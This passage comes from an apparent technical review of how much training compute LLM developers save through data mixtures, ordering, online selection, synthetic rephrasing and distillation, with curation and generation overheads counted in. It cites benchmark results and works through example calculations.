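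The best place for high-quality data may be before the very end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) compares models that differed only in which tenth of the run contained the same high-quality text. The best position was the part of the run whose text the finished model predicted best. When the learning rate drops in steps, this can be well before the end. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that when the learning rate falls linearly to zero, the finished model did best on text from only slightly before the final batches.

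### Selecting examples during training

Online selection chooses examples while the model trains. One method, RHO loss, applies DoReMi's idea of learnability to single examples. A small model first trains on held-out text. At each step, the software draws a large batch of candidates and subtracts the small model's loss on each from the main model's loss. The main model then trains only on the candidates with the highest differences. JEST, a later method for models that match images with captions, scores examples jointly in batches.

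A simpler method, selective backprop, favors the examples with the highest loss. This can waste compute on garbled text, which stays hard to predict no matter how long the model trains. RHO loss avoids much of this problem because garbled text is hard for the small model too.

In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) tested RHO loss and selective backprop on BERT, an older type of language model that fills in missing words. Each model had 120 million parameters and a training budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours on one reference graphics card. Every method, including the baseline with randomly chosen examples, completed its learning-rate decay within that budget. After 24 hours, loss on held-out text was 2.10 for the baseline, 2.16 for RHO loss and 2.18 for selective backprop.

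Selection takes computing time that the baseline can spend on training, so Kaddour and colleagues also ran a 12-hour comparison that did not count the time spent on selection. Training with RHO loss then gave a slightly lower loss than the baseline (2.19 against 2.21) but a lower score on GLUE, a set of language tests (77.2 against 77.8), so the overhead was not the only reason the methods failed to help. These were small models of a type that few developers now train, so the result doesn't rule out gains elsewhere, but it shows that a promising way of scoring individual examples need not produce a better model. Liang and colleagues argue for systems that select, mix and reweight data throughout training, but they present no experiments of their own to show how much compute this would save.

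### The learning-rate-schedule error

Kaddour and colleagues found a common error in earlier claims of faster training, including the original work on selective backprop. These claims relied on checkpoints from the middle of a run, which understate what a method could have achieved with that much compute because a model usually reaches its best performance only after its learning rate has fallen.

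Suppose a baseline planned for 100,000 steps scores 60 at step 50,000, when its learning rate is still high, and 66 at the end. A new method planned for 50,000 steps finishes at 64. The baseline reaches 64 at about step 90,000, so the new method appears to have a multiplier of 1.8. But a baseline planned for 50,000 steps might also have finished at 64, in which case the new method saves no compute.

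The error can appear even when both runs have the same number of steps. If the new method's steps take less computation, its run finishes sooner, and a comparison at that moment measures the baseline partway through its schedule. Kaddour and colleagues recommend giving each method the same budget, lowering the learning rate fully within it, and comparing only the final models. They found the same problem in claims about model design and optimizers. The Sophia optimizer had a reported twofold speed-up, but it gave no speed-up in the BERT tests, even when its extra computation was not counted.

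DoReMi's comparison has the opposite bias. Its 75,000-step result comes from partway through a 200,000-step run, while the baseline's comes from the end of its run. If the learning rate was still falling, a run planned for 75,000 steps would have scored higher, and the true saving on The Pile would be more than a factor of 2.6. Curriculum experiments can also understate the gain, because researchers often test sorted data with a learning-rate schedule that suits random order.

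### How the gains compare with filtering

Filtering gave multipliers of about 2 for a good classifier and perhaps 5 for a whole pipeline. The main results for mixtures, order and online selection are:

| Change | Baseline | Scale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi mixture | The Pile's default shares | 8B parameters, 105B tokens | 2.6 times |
| One round of DoReMi | Equal shares of GLaM's sources | 8B, 157B tokens | about none |
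| Olmix mixture | Natural proportions | 1B, 100B tokens | 3.05 times |
| Sorting, averaging and mild decay | Random order, standard decay | 1.5B, 30B tokens | 1.64 points |
| RHO loss | Random selection | 120M, 24 hours on one card | none |

The multipliers for mixtures are similar to those for filters, but multiplying the two would count some gains twice, because giving more weight to the useful topics in a web crawl removes text from the other topics, much as a filter does. The gains from ordering the data are more likely to add to those from filtering, because Luo and colleagues sorted text that had already passed a strict filter. However, the gains from ordering are one or two percentage points of accuracy, and none of these studies converts them into compute.

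Data mixtures and the timing of good data have the best evidence at the largest scales tested. DoReMi's saving on The Pile was measured in runs of about 5e21 FLOP. The method from the study of training re-evaluation curves improved a model with 3.9 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, or about 2e22 FLOP. Sorting all the training data by quality has support only at much smaller scales, and online selection showed no reliable gain even in small models.

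Frontier runs are thousands of times larger than mixture experiments and may have to repeat their best sources, but most of these experiments ignore repetition. None of the six earlier methods that *Olmix* reviews limits repetition when choosing a mixture. Adding such limits considerably changed the recommended shares of the sources, so the best mixture for a small run may be wrong for a run that runs out of new data from its best sources.

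## Measured speed-ups from synthetic pretraining data

Synthetic data adds new text, unlike filtering and mixing. Developers have reported pretraining speed-ups from it ranging from none to 10x. The reported gain depends mostly on what the generator model wrote and on the quality of the ordinary web text used for comparison.

Researchers make synthetic pretraining text in three main ways. In rephrasing, a language model rewrites real web pages, so most of the facts come from the pages. In textbook generation, the model is given only a topic or a few keywords, so the facts come from its own training. In seed-based generation, the model writes many questions, answers and exercises about each document in a small, trusted collection.

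### What rephrasing does to a page

Suppose a forum page reads: "HOME > BIKES > HELP. chain kept slipping, turns out it was worn lol. shop guy says change it every 3000 km, mine had done 9000!! new one was 25 euros. SHARE THIS POST". A rephrasing model could turn this invented page into any of the following:

| Format | Output |
|---|---|
| Encyclopedia prose | Bicycle chains wear with use, and a worn chain can slip. One guideline is to replace the chain every 3,000 km. |
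| FAQ | Why does a bicycle chain slip? It may be worn. How long does a chain last? About 3,000 km. |
| Math problem | A chain costs €25 and lasts 3,000 km. How much do chains cost over 9,000 km? 9,000 ÷ 3,000 = 3 chains, and 3 × €25 = €75. |

The rewrites drop the menu text and the chatter but add no facts about bicycles. The math version also includes a worked calculation that isn't on the page.

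### phi and WRAP

In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1, a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 6 billion tokens of selected web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. After four days of training on eight A100 chips, it solved 50.6% of the short programming tasks in the HumanEval test at the first attempt. The last stage of training used coding exercises close in form to the test, so the score is weak evidence of general savings in compute.

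Its successor, phi-1.5, added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic, textbook-like text on 20,000 chosen topics. The only non-synthetic text in its training data was 6 billion tokens of filtered code. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), building such a dataset requires choosing topics carefully and understanding the gaps in the model's knowledge, as well as computing power.

*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) introduced WRAP, which trains models on real web pages together with rewritten versions. Maini and colleagues tested it on C4 with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and reported about three times faster pretraining, perplexity more than 10% lower on parts of The Pile, and accuracy more than 2% higher across 13 tasks.

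C4 is only lightly filtered, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024) repeated the C4 experiment, extended it to four languages, and found that the gains shrink as the quality of the original text rises. A developer who already has well-filtered text should therefore expect a speed-up of less than 3x from the same method.

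### BeyondWeb

The best-known recent figures come from *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025). The paper tests BeyondWeb, a rephrasing method that is part of the data curation product DatologyAI sells. It compares BeyondWeb with RedPajama, a lightly filtered public web dataset, and with Nemotron-Synth, the part of Nemotron-CC's rephrased text that comes from high-quality pages.

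A model with 8 billion parameters averaged 56.6% on 14 benchmarks after training on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama. The same model reached that accuracy with only 23.2 billion tokens of BeyondWeb, a reported 7.7-fold speed-up. It needed 66.2 billion tokens of BeyondWeb to match the 61.1% it reached with 180 billion tokens of Nemotron-Synth, a 2.7-fold speed-up. Both speed-ups are based on the training tokens needed to reach the same accuracy and exclude the compute used to generate the synthetic text.

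The 7.7-fold speed-up reflects both filtering and rewriting. RedPajama is close to raw web text, while BeyondWeb started from a selected part of DataComp-LM's data, and a whole filtering pipeline can give a multiplier of about 5 without any rewriting. However, the ratio may understate BeyondWeb's lead over RedPajama, because the 8-billion-parameter model had seen only about 3 tokens per parameter after 23.2 billion tokens, and a smaller model would have made better use of that compute.

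The finished runs also support the 2.7 figure. A BeyondWeb model with 3 billion parameters scored 60.8%, almost the same as the Nemotron-Synth model with 8 billion. Both were trained on the same number of tokens, so the smaller model used 2.7 times less compute.

In a smaller experiment that separates the effect of rewriting from that of filtering, DatologyAI trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Training on two passes through 10 billion tokens of high-quality web text gave a score of 45.5%. Replacing the second pass with an ordinary rephrased version of the same text gave 49.2%, and BeyondWeb gave 50.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from ordinary rephrasing, and DatologyAI's own refinements added about one percentage point.

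### How much to mix in

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared rephrasing with textbook generation using the same training recipe. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter generator rewrote unfiltered Common Crawl pages, either as clear prose or as questions and answers, and wrote textbook chapters from keywords. They measured loss on held-out English text from 15 sources, mostly parts of The Pile.

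| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased text only | No faster |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | 5 to 10 times faster to the same loss at larger data budgets |
| Textbooks only | Notably higher loss |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Higher loss |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |

In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was around 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

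The speed-up grows with the data budget because the curves approach different floors. For a model of fixed size, Kang and colleagues fitted loss as

L(D) = B/D^β + E

where D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 1, β is 0.3 and D is in billions of tokens, and that the mixture lowers the floor from 2.50 to 2.45. Web text then needs 14 billion tokens to match 10 billion tokens of the mixture, a ratio of 1.4. It needs 210 billion to match 100 billion, and 5,400 billion to match 1,000 billion. The difference in the floor never changes, but the ratio rises from 1.4 to 5.4.

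The study's data-scaling curves are for a 1-billion-parameter model, for which about 20 billion tokens would be compute-optimal. A developer with a larger budget could also train a larger model on web text and reach a lower loss than the smaller model can, so the compute multiplier at the best model size is probably smaller than 5 to 10. When Kang and colleagues varied model size at a fixed 50 billion tokens, synthetic data looked less favorable for larger models. The baseline was also unfiltered, so filtering alone might have produced some of the gain.

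### Which formats work best

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) used stronger baselines. It trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, half of them rephrased and half taken from the FineWeb pages that scored highest for educational value. The scores below are averages over 12 benchmarks. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, wrote the rephrased half in all but the first two rows.

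| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Top-rated FineWeb pages only | 11.8 |
| DCLM only | 13.8 |
| With summaries | 13.0 |
| With Wikipedia-style prose | 13.1 |
| With tutorials | 14.3 |
| With FAQs | 14.5 |
| With varied questions and answers | 14.6 |
| With tables and a question about each | 14.8 |
| With math problems | 15.3 |

Structured formats beat both baselines, while plain rewriting beat only the weaker one. Repeated runs varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points, so the order of the middle formats is uncertain.

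The researchers don't report a compute multiplier, but their results for other model sizes give a rough estimate. A 500-million-parameter model trained with the math format scored 12.1, higher than the 1.2-billion-parameter model trained only on top-rated FineWeb pages. Both were trained on 21 billion tokens, so the multiplier over those pages is at least 2.4. Interpolation between the two sizes suggests that a model with about 800 million parameters would match the DCLM score, so the multiplier over DCLM is about 1.5.

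The gains varied across tests. In an experiment with a better generator, the table format raised the score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, by 18.7 points over DCLM. That gain alone adds about 1.6 points to the 12-test average. All the structured formats did worse than DCLM on HellaSwag and PIQA, the two common-sense tests that many quality filters also fail to improve. Mixing in real web text recovered much of this loss. With FAQs, for example, the average was 13.1 for synthetic text alone and 14.5 for the mixture.

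Niklaus and colleagues got the best results when 60% to 80% of the training text was synthetic, about twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. The difference may be partly due to how results were measured. Training on question-and-answer text prepares a model for benchmarks, whereas training on a lot of natural text lowers its loss on natural text.

Large generators brought little benefit. With the math format, the score was 13.8 with a 270-million-parameter generator, 15.3 with 1 billion, and 14.8 with 27 billion. Even when the model being trained had 6.2 billion parameters, moving from a 1-billion to a 12-billion generator added only 0.2 points. The exception was a complicated prompt that required the generator to plan before rewriting, where a 4-billion generator did better than a 1-billion one. In Kang and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion generator beat a 3-billion one, but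 a 70-billion generator was no better than the 8-billion one. In all three studies that varied generator size, including DatologyAI's, the benefit leveled off somewhere between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

The choice of generator family mattered more. SmolLM2, whose fine-tuning data included rewriting tasks, produced the best training text, although only 68% of its sampled math outputs had complete solutions. Qwen 3 followed the instructions every time but wrote in a rigid template, and 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with the same word. The researchers used SmolLM2 to build FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens, at a small fraction of the usual generation cost. The table version of FinePhrase scored 17.2.

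### SYNTH and the factuality score

*It's All Training* (2026) returns to phi-1.5's idea of training on almost no real text. Pleias, an AI developer, and its academic partners built SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens, mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model writes questions about each passage under randomly chosen constraints on type, difficulty, language and style. A second model answers them using that passage and a related one, and writes out its reasoning. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, so that models trained on SYNTH learn not to answer every question. The corpus also includes arithmetic, editing, creative writing and multiple-choice questions.

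The claim of 10 to 140 times fewer training tokens rests on a test of factual precision. The researchers asked each model about 500 subjects, then had another model split the answers into individual statements and check them against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 32.4% of the statements from a SYNTH model with about 350 million parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens. Three open models of similar size, trained on 2 to 28 trillion tokens, scored between 19.4% and 26.6%.

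All 500 subjects came from SYNTH's own seed articles. The researchers tested their largest model on 600 Wikipedia subjects outside the seeds. It declined to answer on 67% of them, compared with 20% of the seed subjects, and the precision of the checkable claims in its answers fell from 82% to 62%. A web-trained model that uses as many parameters per token declined on only 7% and kept a precision of 81%. The score therefore measures how efficiently a model memorizes a chosen collection, along with some useful caution about subjects outside it. It does not show that 10 to 140 times less data gives equal general ability.

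Results on broader tests are more mixed. The SYNTH model with 600 million parameters trailed Qwen3-0.6B by 4.7 points on 22 multiple-choice tests and by 0.7 points on eight open-ended ones, but Qwen's model was trained on over 200 times as many tokens. The SYNTH model did worst on tests that need broad web knowledge. Models trained with the same compute on Wikipedia or on educational PDFs fell 11 to 17 points behind SYNTH, even after brief training on answering questions. But those models had far less practice with questions and multiple-choice answers, and the Wikipedia model was trained on the same text for about 17 epochs. None of the equal-compute runs used a dataset like DCLM.

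Niklaus and colleagues compared an earlier release of SYNTH with DCLM as training text, and SYNTH scored 10.0 while DCLM scored 13.8. Their tests may disadvantage SYNTH because they don't let a model reason before answering. Still, the result doesn't support a large general speed-up.

### Speed-ups by baseline

The multipliers marked with an asterisk are converted from published scores.

| Synthetic data | Baseline | Measure | Speed-up |
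|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | C4 | Pretraining speed | about 3 |
| One third rephrased | Unfiltered Common Crawl | Loss | 5 to 10 |
| BeyondWeb | RedPajama | 14 benchmarks | 7.7 |
| BeyondWeb | Nemotron-Synth | 14 benchmarks | 2.7 |
| Half math problems | Top-rated FineWeb pages | 12 benchmarks | at least 2.4* |
| Half math problems | DCLM | 12 benchmarks | about 1.5* |
| SYNTH | Open models of similar size | Facts about its seed articles | 10 to 140 times fewer tokens |

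The large general speed-ups are all relative to weak web text. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, Nemotron's high-quality synthetic text scored almost the same as DCLM, which is well-filtered web text (13.5 against 13.8), so BeyondWeb's 2.7-fold speed-up over Nemotron's synthetic text may also be a fair guess at its speed-up over well-filtered text. The evidence best fits a speed-up of 1.5 to 3 times over good filtering, but only for models of up to 8 billion parameters and mostly on question answering.

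### Why rewriting helps

One explanation for the gains is that rewriting removes filler, so each token carries more information. DatologyAI tested this by asking a model to summarize web pages. Adding the summaries raised accuracy from 45.5% to 46.7%, close to the 47.1% from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a much larger model wrote from prompts. Niklaus and colleagues found a similar effect when they added summaries to FineWeb's top-rated pages, which raised the score from 11.8 to 13.0. In both studies other formats did much better than summaries, so removing filler accounts for only part of the gain.

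Another possibility is that rewriting brings the text closer to the format of the test. Maini and colleagues credit part of WRAP's gain to this, and the jump on SQuAD fits this explanation well. DatologyAI tested the effect without synthetic data by raising the share of naturally conversational pages from under 4% to 50%. Accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, and nearly all of that gain had appeared by the time the share reached 20%. Format also can't easily explain why Kang and colleagues' mixtures lowered loss on ordinary prose.

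Rewriting may also help because it varies the wording of the same facts instead of repeating identical text. SmolLM2's success despite its errors and the poor result from Qwen 3's rigid template both support this. In DatologyAI's trillion-token runs, question-and-answer rewrites helped early, but their gains then leveled off, while BeyondWeb's more varied text kept adding to its lead. The comparison favors DatologyAI's own product, BeyondWeb, but the independent evidence on templates supports the same conclusion.

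Finally, the generator may add knowledge that the source text lacks. This is likely for phi and for SYNTH's reasoning, both of which used stronger models. The evidence is weaker for rephrasing. Larger generators stopped producing better training text at about 8 billion parameters or fewer, even though still larger models contain more knowledge. Among four generators that DatologyAI compared, the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best data. However, even a small generator has usually trained on trillions of tokens, far more than the models in these experiments, so it may still add some knowledge.

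### Model collapse

Training on model output can also make models worse. Model collapse is the decline that occurs when each generation of models trains on text from the one before. Rare material disappears first. If a phrase occurs in one real document in 100,000, a model that reproduces this frequency exactly still has a 61% chance of never using it in 50,000 documents. If the phrase is missing, the next model, trained only on those documents, cannot learn it or pass it on.

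The severe form of model collapse requires several generations of training with little or no fresh real text. *Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that developers can avoid catastrophic outcomes by keeping real data and adding to it. But it also describes a result called strong model collapse, in which a synthetic share as small as 0.1% stops a model from improving with more data. Kang and colleagues give the figure as 1%. They note that the theory uses simplified models such as regression, and that the language experiment used a 124-million-parameter model trained on a collection of stories.

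Their own results from 2025 contradict the strong claim for rephrased text. Mixtures of real and rephrased text showed no decline at any scale they tested, and the mixtures had a lower fitted loss floor than web text alone. They consider the higher loss from textbooks consistent with model collapse, but a mixture with one-third textbooks came to outperform pure web text as the data budget grew, the opposite of what strong collapse would produce. The poor results at small budgets could be due to narrow coverage rather than collapse.

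These experiments cover a single generation, so they can't rule out damage that builds up slowly over many generations. An average score can also hide harm from later rounds of training. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning on accumulated synthetic data. On school mathematics problems, the model's strong skills improved further while its weak ones got worse. This result is for fine-tuning, which uses much narrower data than pretraining.

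### Stretching a scarce corpus

A developer who runs out of good text can repeat it or generate more from it. Training on the same text twice lowers scores only slightly compared with using new text, but many passes lower them much more. In DatologyAI's test, a model trained twice on 10 billion tokens scored 45.5%, against 46.2% for one trained on 20 billion different tokens. Having a model continue the existing documents also gave 46.2%, though the model that wrote the continuations may have added outside knowledge.

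Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, tested synthetic data in the case where a model makes many passes over a scarce corpus and no stronger model is used to generate the new text. They paired documents on related subjects, such as a research paper and code that implements it. They then trained a model, already pretrained on the same corpus, to write one document of a pair given the other, and used it to generate new documents from the whole corpus. The only outside input was a small model used to find the pairs. The researchers think the method helps by teaching the connections between documents, since ordinary pretraining treats each document separately.

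The baseline repeated the corpus 20 times. According to the repetition law, this is about as useful as training once on 12 times as much unique data. The table shows average accuracy on six question-answering tests.

| Model and training length | Corpus repeated 20 times | With synthetic text | With much more real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B parameters, 200B tokens | 47.7 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| 3B, 1T tokens | 55.4 | 56.2 | 57.1 |
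| 6B, 1T tokens | 58.3 | 59.6 | 60.6 |

Synthetic text closed between 42% and 58% of the gap to training on much more real data. It closed 52% of the gap in perplexity on held-out web text in the shortest run, but only 17% and 29% in the trillion-token runs. All runs used the same training settings, but Fang and colleagues found that repeated data needs stronger weight decay, so a better-tuned baseline might have reduced the advantage of synthetic text.

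Training on new text generated from a scarce corpus can thus work better than repeating the corpus many more times, but it does not fully replace new sources. Generating text also introduces errors. Automated checks found verifiable mistakes in 15.1% of the synthetic documents from the smallest experiment and 6.5% from the largest, compared with 1.8% of real documents. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) proposes generating new text only once further passes over the existing text stop lowering the loss. It also proposes rewarding the generator both for staying faithful to its source and for covering what the model has not yet learned.

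## Counting the compute spent on curating and generating data

Most published multipliers compare only the final training runs. They leave out the compute that went into scoring documents, testing filters and writing synthetic text. A net multiplier includes it:

net multiplier = B / (T + K/n)

B is the training compute the baseline needs, T is the training compute needed with the better data, K is the compute spent making that data, and n is the number of training runs that use it.

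Suppose better data cuts a training run from 1e23 to 2e22 FLOP, a gross multiplier of 5. A generator model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. Ignoring the compute for reading prompts, a generator with 3 billion parameters needs 6e21 FLOP to write 1 trillion tokens. The total is then 2.6e22 FLOP, and the net multiplier is 3.8. A generator with 70 billion parameters needs 1.4e23 FLOP for the same amount of text, which is more than the whole baseline run. If only one run uses the text, the net multiplier is 0.6, and the developer would have used less compute by training on ordinary web text. If ten runs share the text, the net multiplier rises to 2.9.

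Dividing the formula through by T shows how much overhead a gain can bear:

net multiplier = gross multiplier / (1 + K/(nT))

With a gross multiplier of 5, curating and generating the data can use up to four times as much compute as the training run before the gain disappears, but with a multiplier of 1.2 it can use only a fifth as much. Small refinements to an already good dataset therefore have to take little compute or be reused across many training runs.

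### Measured overheads

Few developers report how much compute they use to curate and generate data. *MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) itemizes the compute used for curation for a family of reasoning models with up to 950 million parameters. Curation took about 6,800 GPU-hours. About 6,200 were used to compute influence scores, which estimate how much training on a given example would lower the loss on a set of target texts. Another 400 were used to train models with one dataset left out, to measure its contribution, and 200 to choose representative samples. Training took 38,600 GPU-hours, so curation made up 15% of the total. Including curation at that share would reduce a gross multiplier of 2 to 1.7.

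The real overhead was higher because the count leaves out the compute that others had already spent filtering or generating the starting datasets, such as FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia. It also leaves out training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model used as a teacher during mid-training.

Deduplication can take much less compute. In *ManufactuBERT*, Armingaud and Besançon (2025) continued training RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on text about manufacturing that a classifier had selected from FineWeb. They trained one model on all of this text and another on what remained after deduplication, which removed about 80% of the documents. The second model reached the first one's final score in an estimated 11,308 steps instead of 17,500, or 35% fewer.

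Deduplicating the data cut the energy for training from 102,200 to 66,032 watt-hours. Deduplication used 2,606 watt-hours, and counting these lowers the saving to 32.8% and the multiplier from 1.55 to 1.49. The overhead was small because most of the work ran on ordinary processors, and the one step that needed a GPU took 3.6 hours. However, the estimate rests on a single benchmark, which tests whether a model can recognize technical terms in scientific abstracts.

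### When selection costs more than it saves

Some selection methods use so much compute that the developer would do better to spend it on training. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) tested this for fine-tuning, where a developer adapts an existing model to a task. They fixed the combined compute budget for selection and training, then fine-tuned more than 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The data pool held about 100 million tokens, and each run used 2.5% to 100% of it.

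The four methods they compared with random choice need very different amounts of compute. BM25 counts the words that a training example shares with examples of the target task. The embedding method compares numerical summaries of meaning produced by a small model. The perplexity method runs a 7-billion-parameter model over every example and uses its loss as the score. LESS, the gradient method, also estimates how training on each example would change the model's loss on the target task. The last two columns compare the published compute for selection with the compute needed to train once on the whole pool.

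| Method | Selection compute (FLOP) | Share of one pass, 7B model | Share of one pass, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1e8 | almost none | almost none |
| Embedding | 4.4e16 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity | 1.5e18 | 33% | 3% |
| Gradient (LESS) | 8.3e18 | 176% | 16% |

For the smallest models, choosing examples with LESS takes more compute than training on all of them. LESS consistently gave the best results when Yin and Rush counted only training compute, but when they also counted selection, BM25 and the embedding method did best at 7 and 13 billion parameters. The perplexity and gradient methods did better than those two only at 70 billion, where the selecting model was a tenth the size of the model being trained. From curves fitted to these runs, Yin and Rush estimate that perplexity selection is worth the compute once the trained model is about 5 times as large as the selecting model,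 and gradient selection once it is about 10 times as large.

LESS can compute its information about the pool once and reuse it to select data for many tasks, but the benefit builds slowly. With a 7-billion-parameter selector, LESS had to be reused across 10 tasks to match the best results available for the same compute, and across 20 to exceed them. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) gives the general rule that compute-intensive selection is justified only when its compute is spread over enough later training.

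Pretraining filters have to be even cheaper, because a filter must score the whole pool and then discards most of it. For each token, scoring takes about a third as much compute per parameter as training. If the scoring model has m parameters, the trained model has N, and the filter keeps a share p of the pool, then

scoring compute / training compute = m / (3 × N × p)

Using a 1-billion-parameter model to score a pool of data and keep a tenth of it would add 48% to the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass over the kept data. This explains why fastText classifiers are appealing, and why a large model rated only a sample of pages for FineWeb-Edu while a small classifier scored the rest.

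### What synthetic text costs

Generating a token takes more compute than scoring one, so the compute spent on synthetic data depends heavily on the choice of generator. Niklaus and colleagues compared the reported compute for four synthetic datasets, including REWIRE, for which a 70-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages, and their own FinePhrase.

| Dataset | Generator | Tokens (billions) | GPU-hours | Tokens per GPU-hour (millions) |
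|---|---|---|---|---|
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 | about 352,000 | 1.1 |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 | over 10,000 | under 2.5 |
| SYNTH | Fine-tuned models | 80 | 4,000 | 20 |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 | about 14,700 | 33 |

FinePhrase took one-thirtieth as much compute per token as REWIRE, and its best version scored higher on the 12-benchmark average, at 17.2 compared with 13.5. In the study's own experiments, generating similar amounts of text took anywhere from 8 GPU-days to over 15 GPU-months, depending on the combination of prompt and generator.

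These figures also show that counting FLOP understates the GPU time that generation takes, because a model writes its output one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. SmolLM2's output corresponds to about 1.7e21 FLOP, or 1.1e17 per GPU-hour. By the same kind of estimate, pretraining the largest MobileLLM-R1 model used about 8.5e17 FLOP per GPU-hour, nearly eight times as much. The comparison is rough, because the chips may differ and the time for FinePhrase includes reading the source pages.

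If the ratio holds, the 3-billion-parameter generator in the worked example would use as much chip time as 4.6e22 FLOP of training, and the net multiplier would be about 1.5 instead of 3.8. At REWIRE's speed, text from the 70-billion-parameter generator would save almost nothing, even if ten runs shared it. Developers pay for chip time, so the lower figures are closer to what a project would save.

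### Failed experiments and human labor

Published compute figures usually cover only the method that worked. The final FinePhrase dataset took 14,700 GPU-hours to generate, but Niklaus and colleagues generated over a trillion tokens in the experiments that led to it, more than twice as many as the dataset contains.

Armingaud and Besançon also report two variants of deduplication that brought no further gain. At the main run's rate of energy use, each 12,500-step test would have used about 73,000 watt-hours. Together, the two tests would therefore have used more than four times the energy that deduplication saves in one training run. A larger developer's tests could use less energy relative to its bigger training runs, but it would also have to test some ideas at larger scales.

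Human labeling rarely appears in these accounts because developers pay for it in wages and fees to data vendors. Its cost can be converted into the amount of compute the same money would buy. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million of labeling is equivalent to 500,000 GPU-hours, about 13 times what was used to train MobileLLM-R1. A multiplier that depends on expert-written examples could be much smaller with this cost included.

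Whether to subtract the compute used for experiments from the gain depends on the purpose. A developer deciding whether a data project is worthwhile should subtract it. A forecaster estimating how much efficiency improves with each doubling of research effort already counts experiments as part of that effort, so subtracting them from the gain would count them twice.

### The generator's own training

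The compute that trained the generator is the hardest to assign. Most projects use an existing model and leave its training compute out of the count. If the 3-billion-parameter generator in the worked example had trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training would have taken 1.8e23 FLOP, almost twice the baseline run. Counting all of that against one run lowers the net multiplier from 3.8 to about 0.5. If a hundred runs shared both the generator and its text, the net multiplier would be 4.6.

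*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) studied the same problem for distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher. The paper found that if the teacher already exists or will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary training up to a level of compute that rises with the size of the student. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is generally better. It also found that even when the teacher is free, ordinary training always wins once the student has enough compute or data. The multiplier from a given teacher therefore shrinks as the student's budget grows, and eventually falls below 1.

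Epoch AI describes a related limit on distillation. If the largest training run so far used 1e25 FLOP, distillation can produce a similar model with less compute, which shifts the curve of performance against compute to the left. But it does not let a developer train a more capable model with the same 1e25 FLOP, because there is no better model to learn from.

Epoch's example is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from BERT. Epoch says it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute, a saving of 30 to 40 times. The 97% and 40% match the original paper, *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019), but the compute figure is doubtful because the paper doesn't report BERT's GPU-hours. It compares DistilBERT's roughly 720 GPU-hours with RoBERTa's roughly 24,600, a ratio of 3%. The saving relative to BERT could be quite different.

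Besides training examples, DistilBERT took its starting parameters from its teacher. The researchers copied every second layer of BERT. Starting from random parameters instead lowered DistilBERT's score on the GLUE language tests by 3.7 points, more than the 2.5-point gap between DistilBERT and BERT. Much of the saving therefore came from compute already used to train BERT. Even if the 3% figure were right, a developer without BERT would have to use 103% of BERT's compute to get a slightly worse model.

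### Progress at the frontier and catching up

A gain from data counts as progress at the frontier if it would help the developer of the world's best model, who has no stronger model to learn from. Better filtering with small classifiers meets this condition. Textbooks written by a much stronger model, like those used to train phi-1, mainly help other developers catch up. Copying a stronger model can help laboratories with little compute compete with the largest ones, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that it can't help them overtake those laboratories.

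A frontier developer can still use distillation in-house, training one very large model to teach smaller ones that cost less to run. Epoch thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5. When distillation is done in-house, the teacher's training compute counts toward the project's total, and the benefit is mostly cheaper models at a capability level the developer has already reached.

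Rephrasing is harder to classify. Small generators improved training text for models several times their size, which suggests that a frontier developer could benefit too. But size is a poor measure of strength here, and the student may still have been learning from a better-trained model. A 1-billion-parameter generator trained on 2 trillion tokens has used 1.2e22 FLOP, about 15 times as much as the largest student in the tests by Niklaus and colleagues.

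The synthetic bootstrapping experiments by Yang and colleagues are better evidence of a gain that would persist at the frontier, because their generator had trained only on the same limited corpus as the baseline.

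## Open pretraining datasets since 2019 as a record of progress

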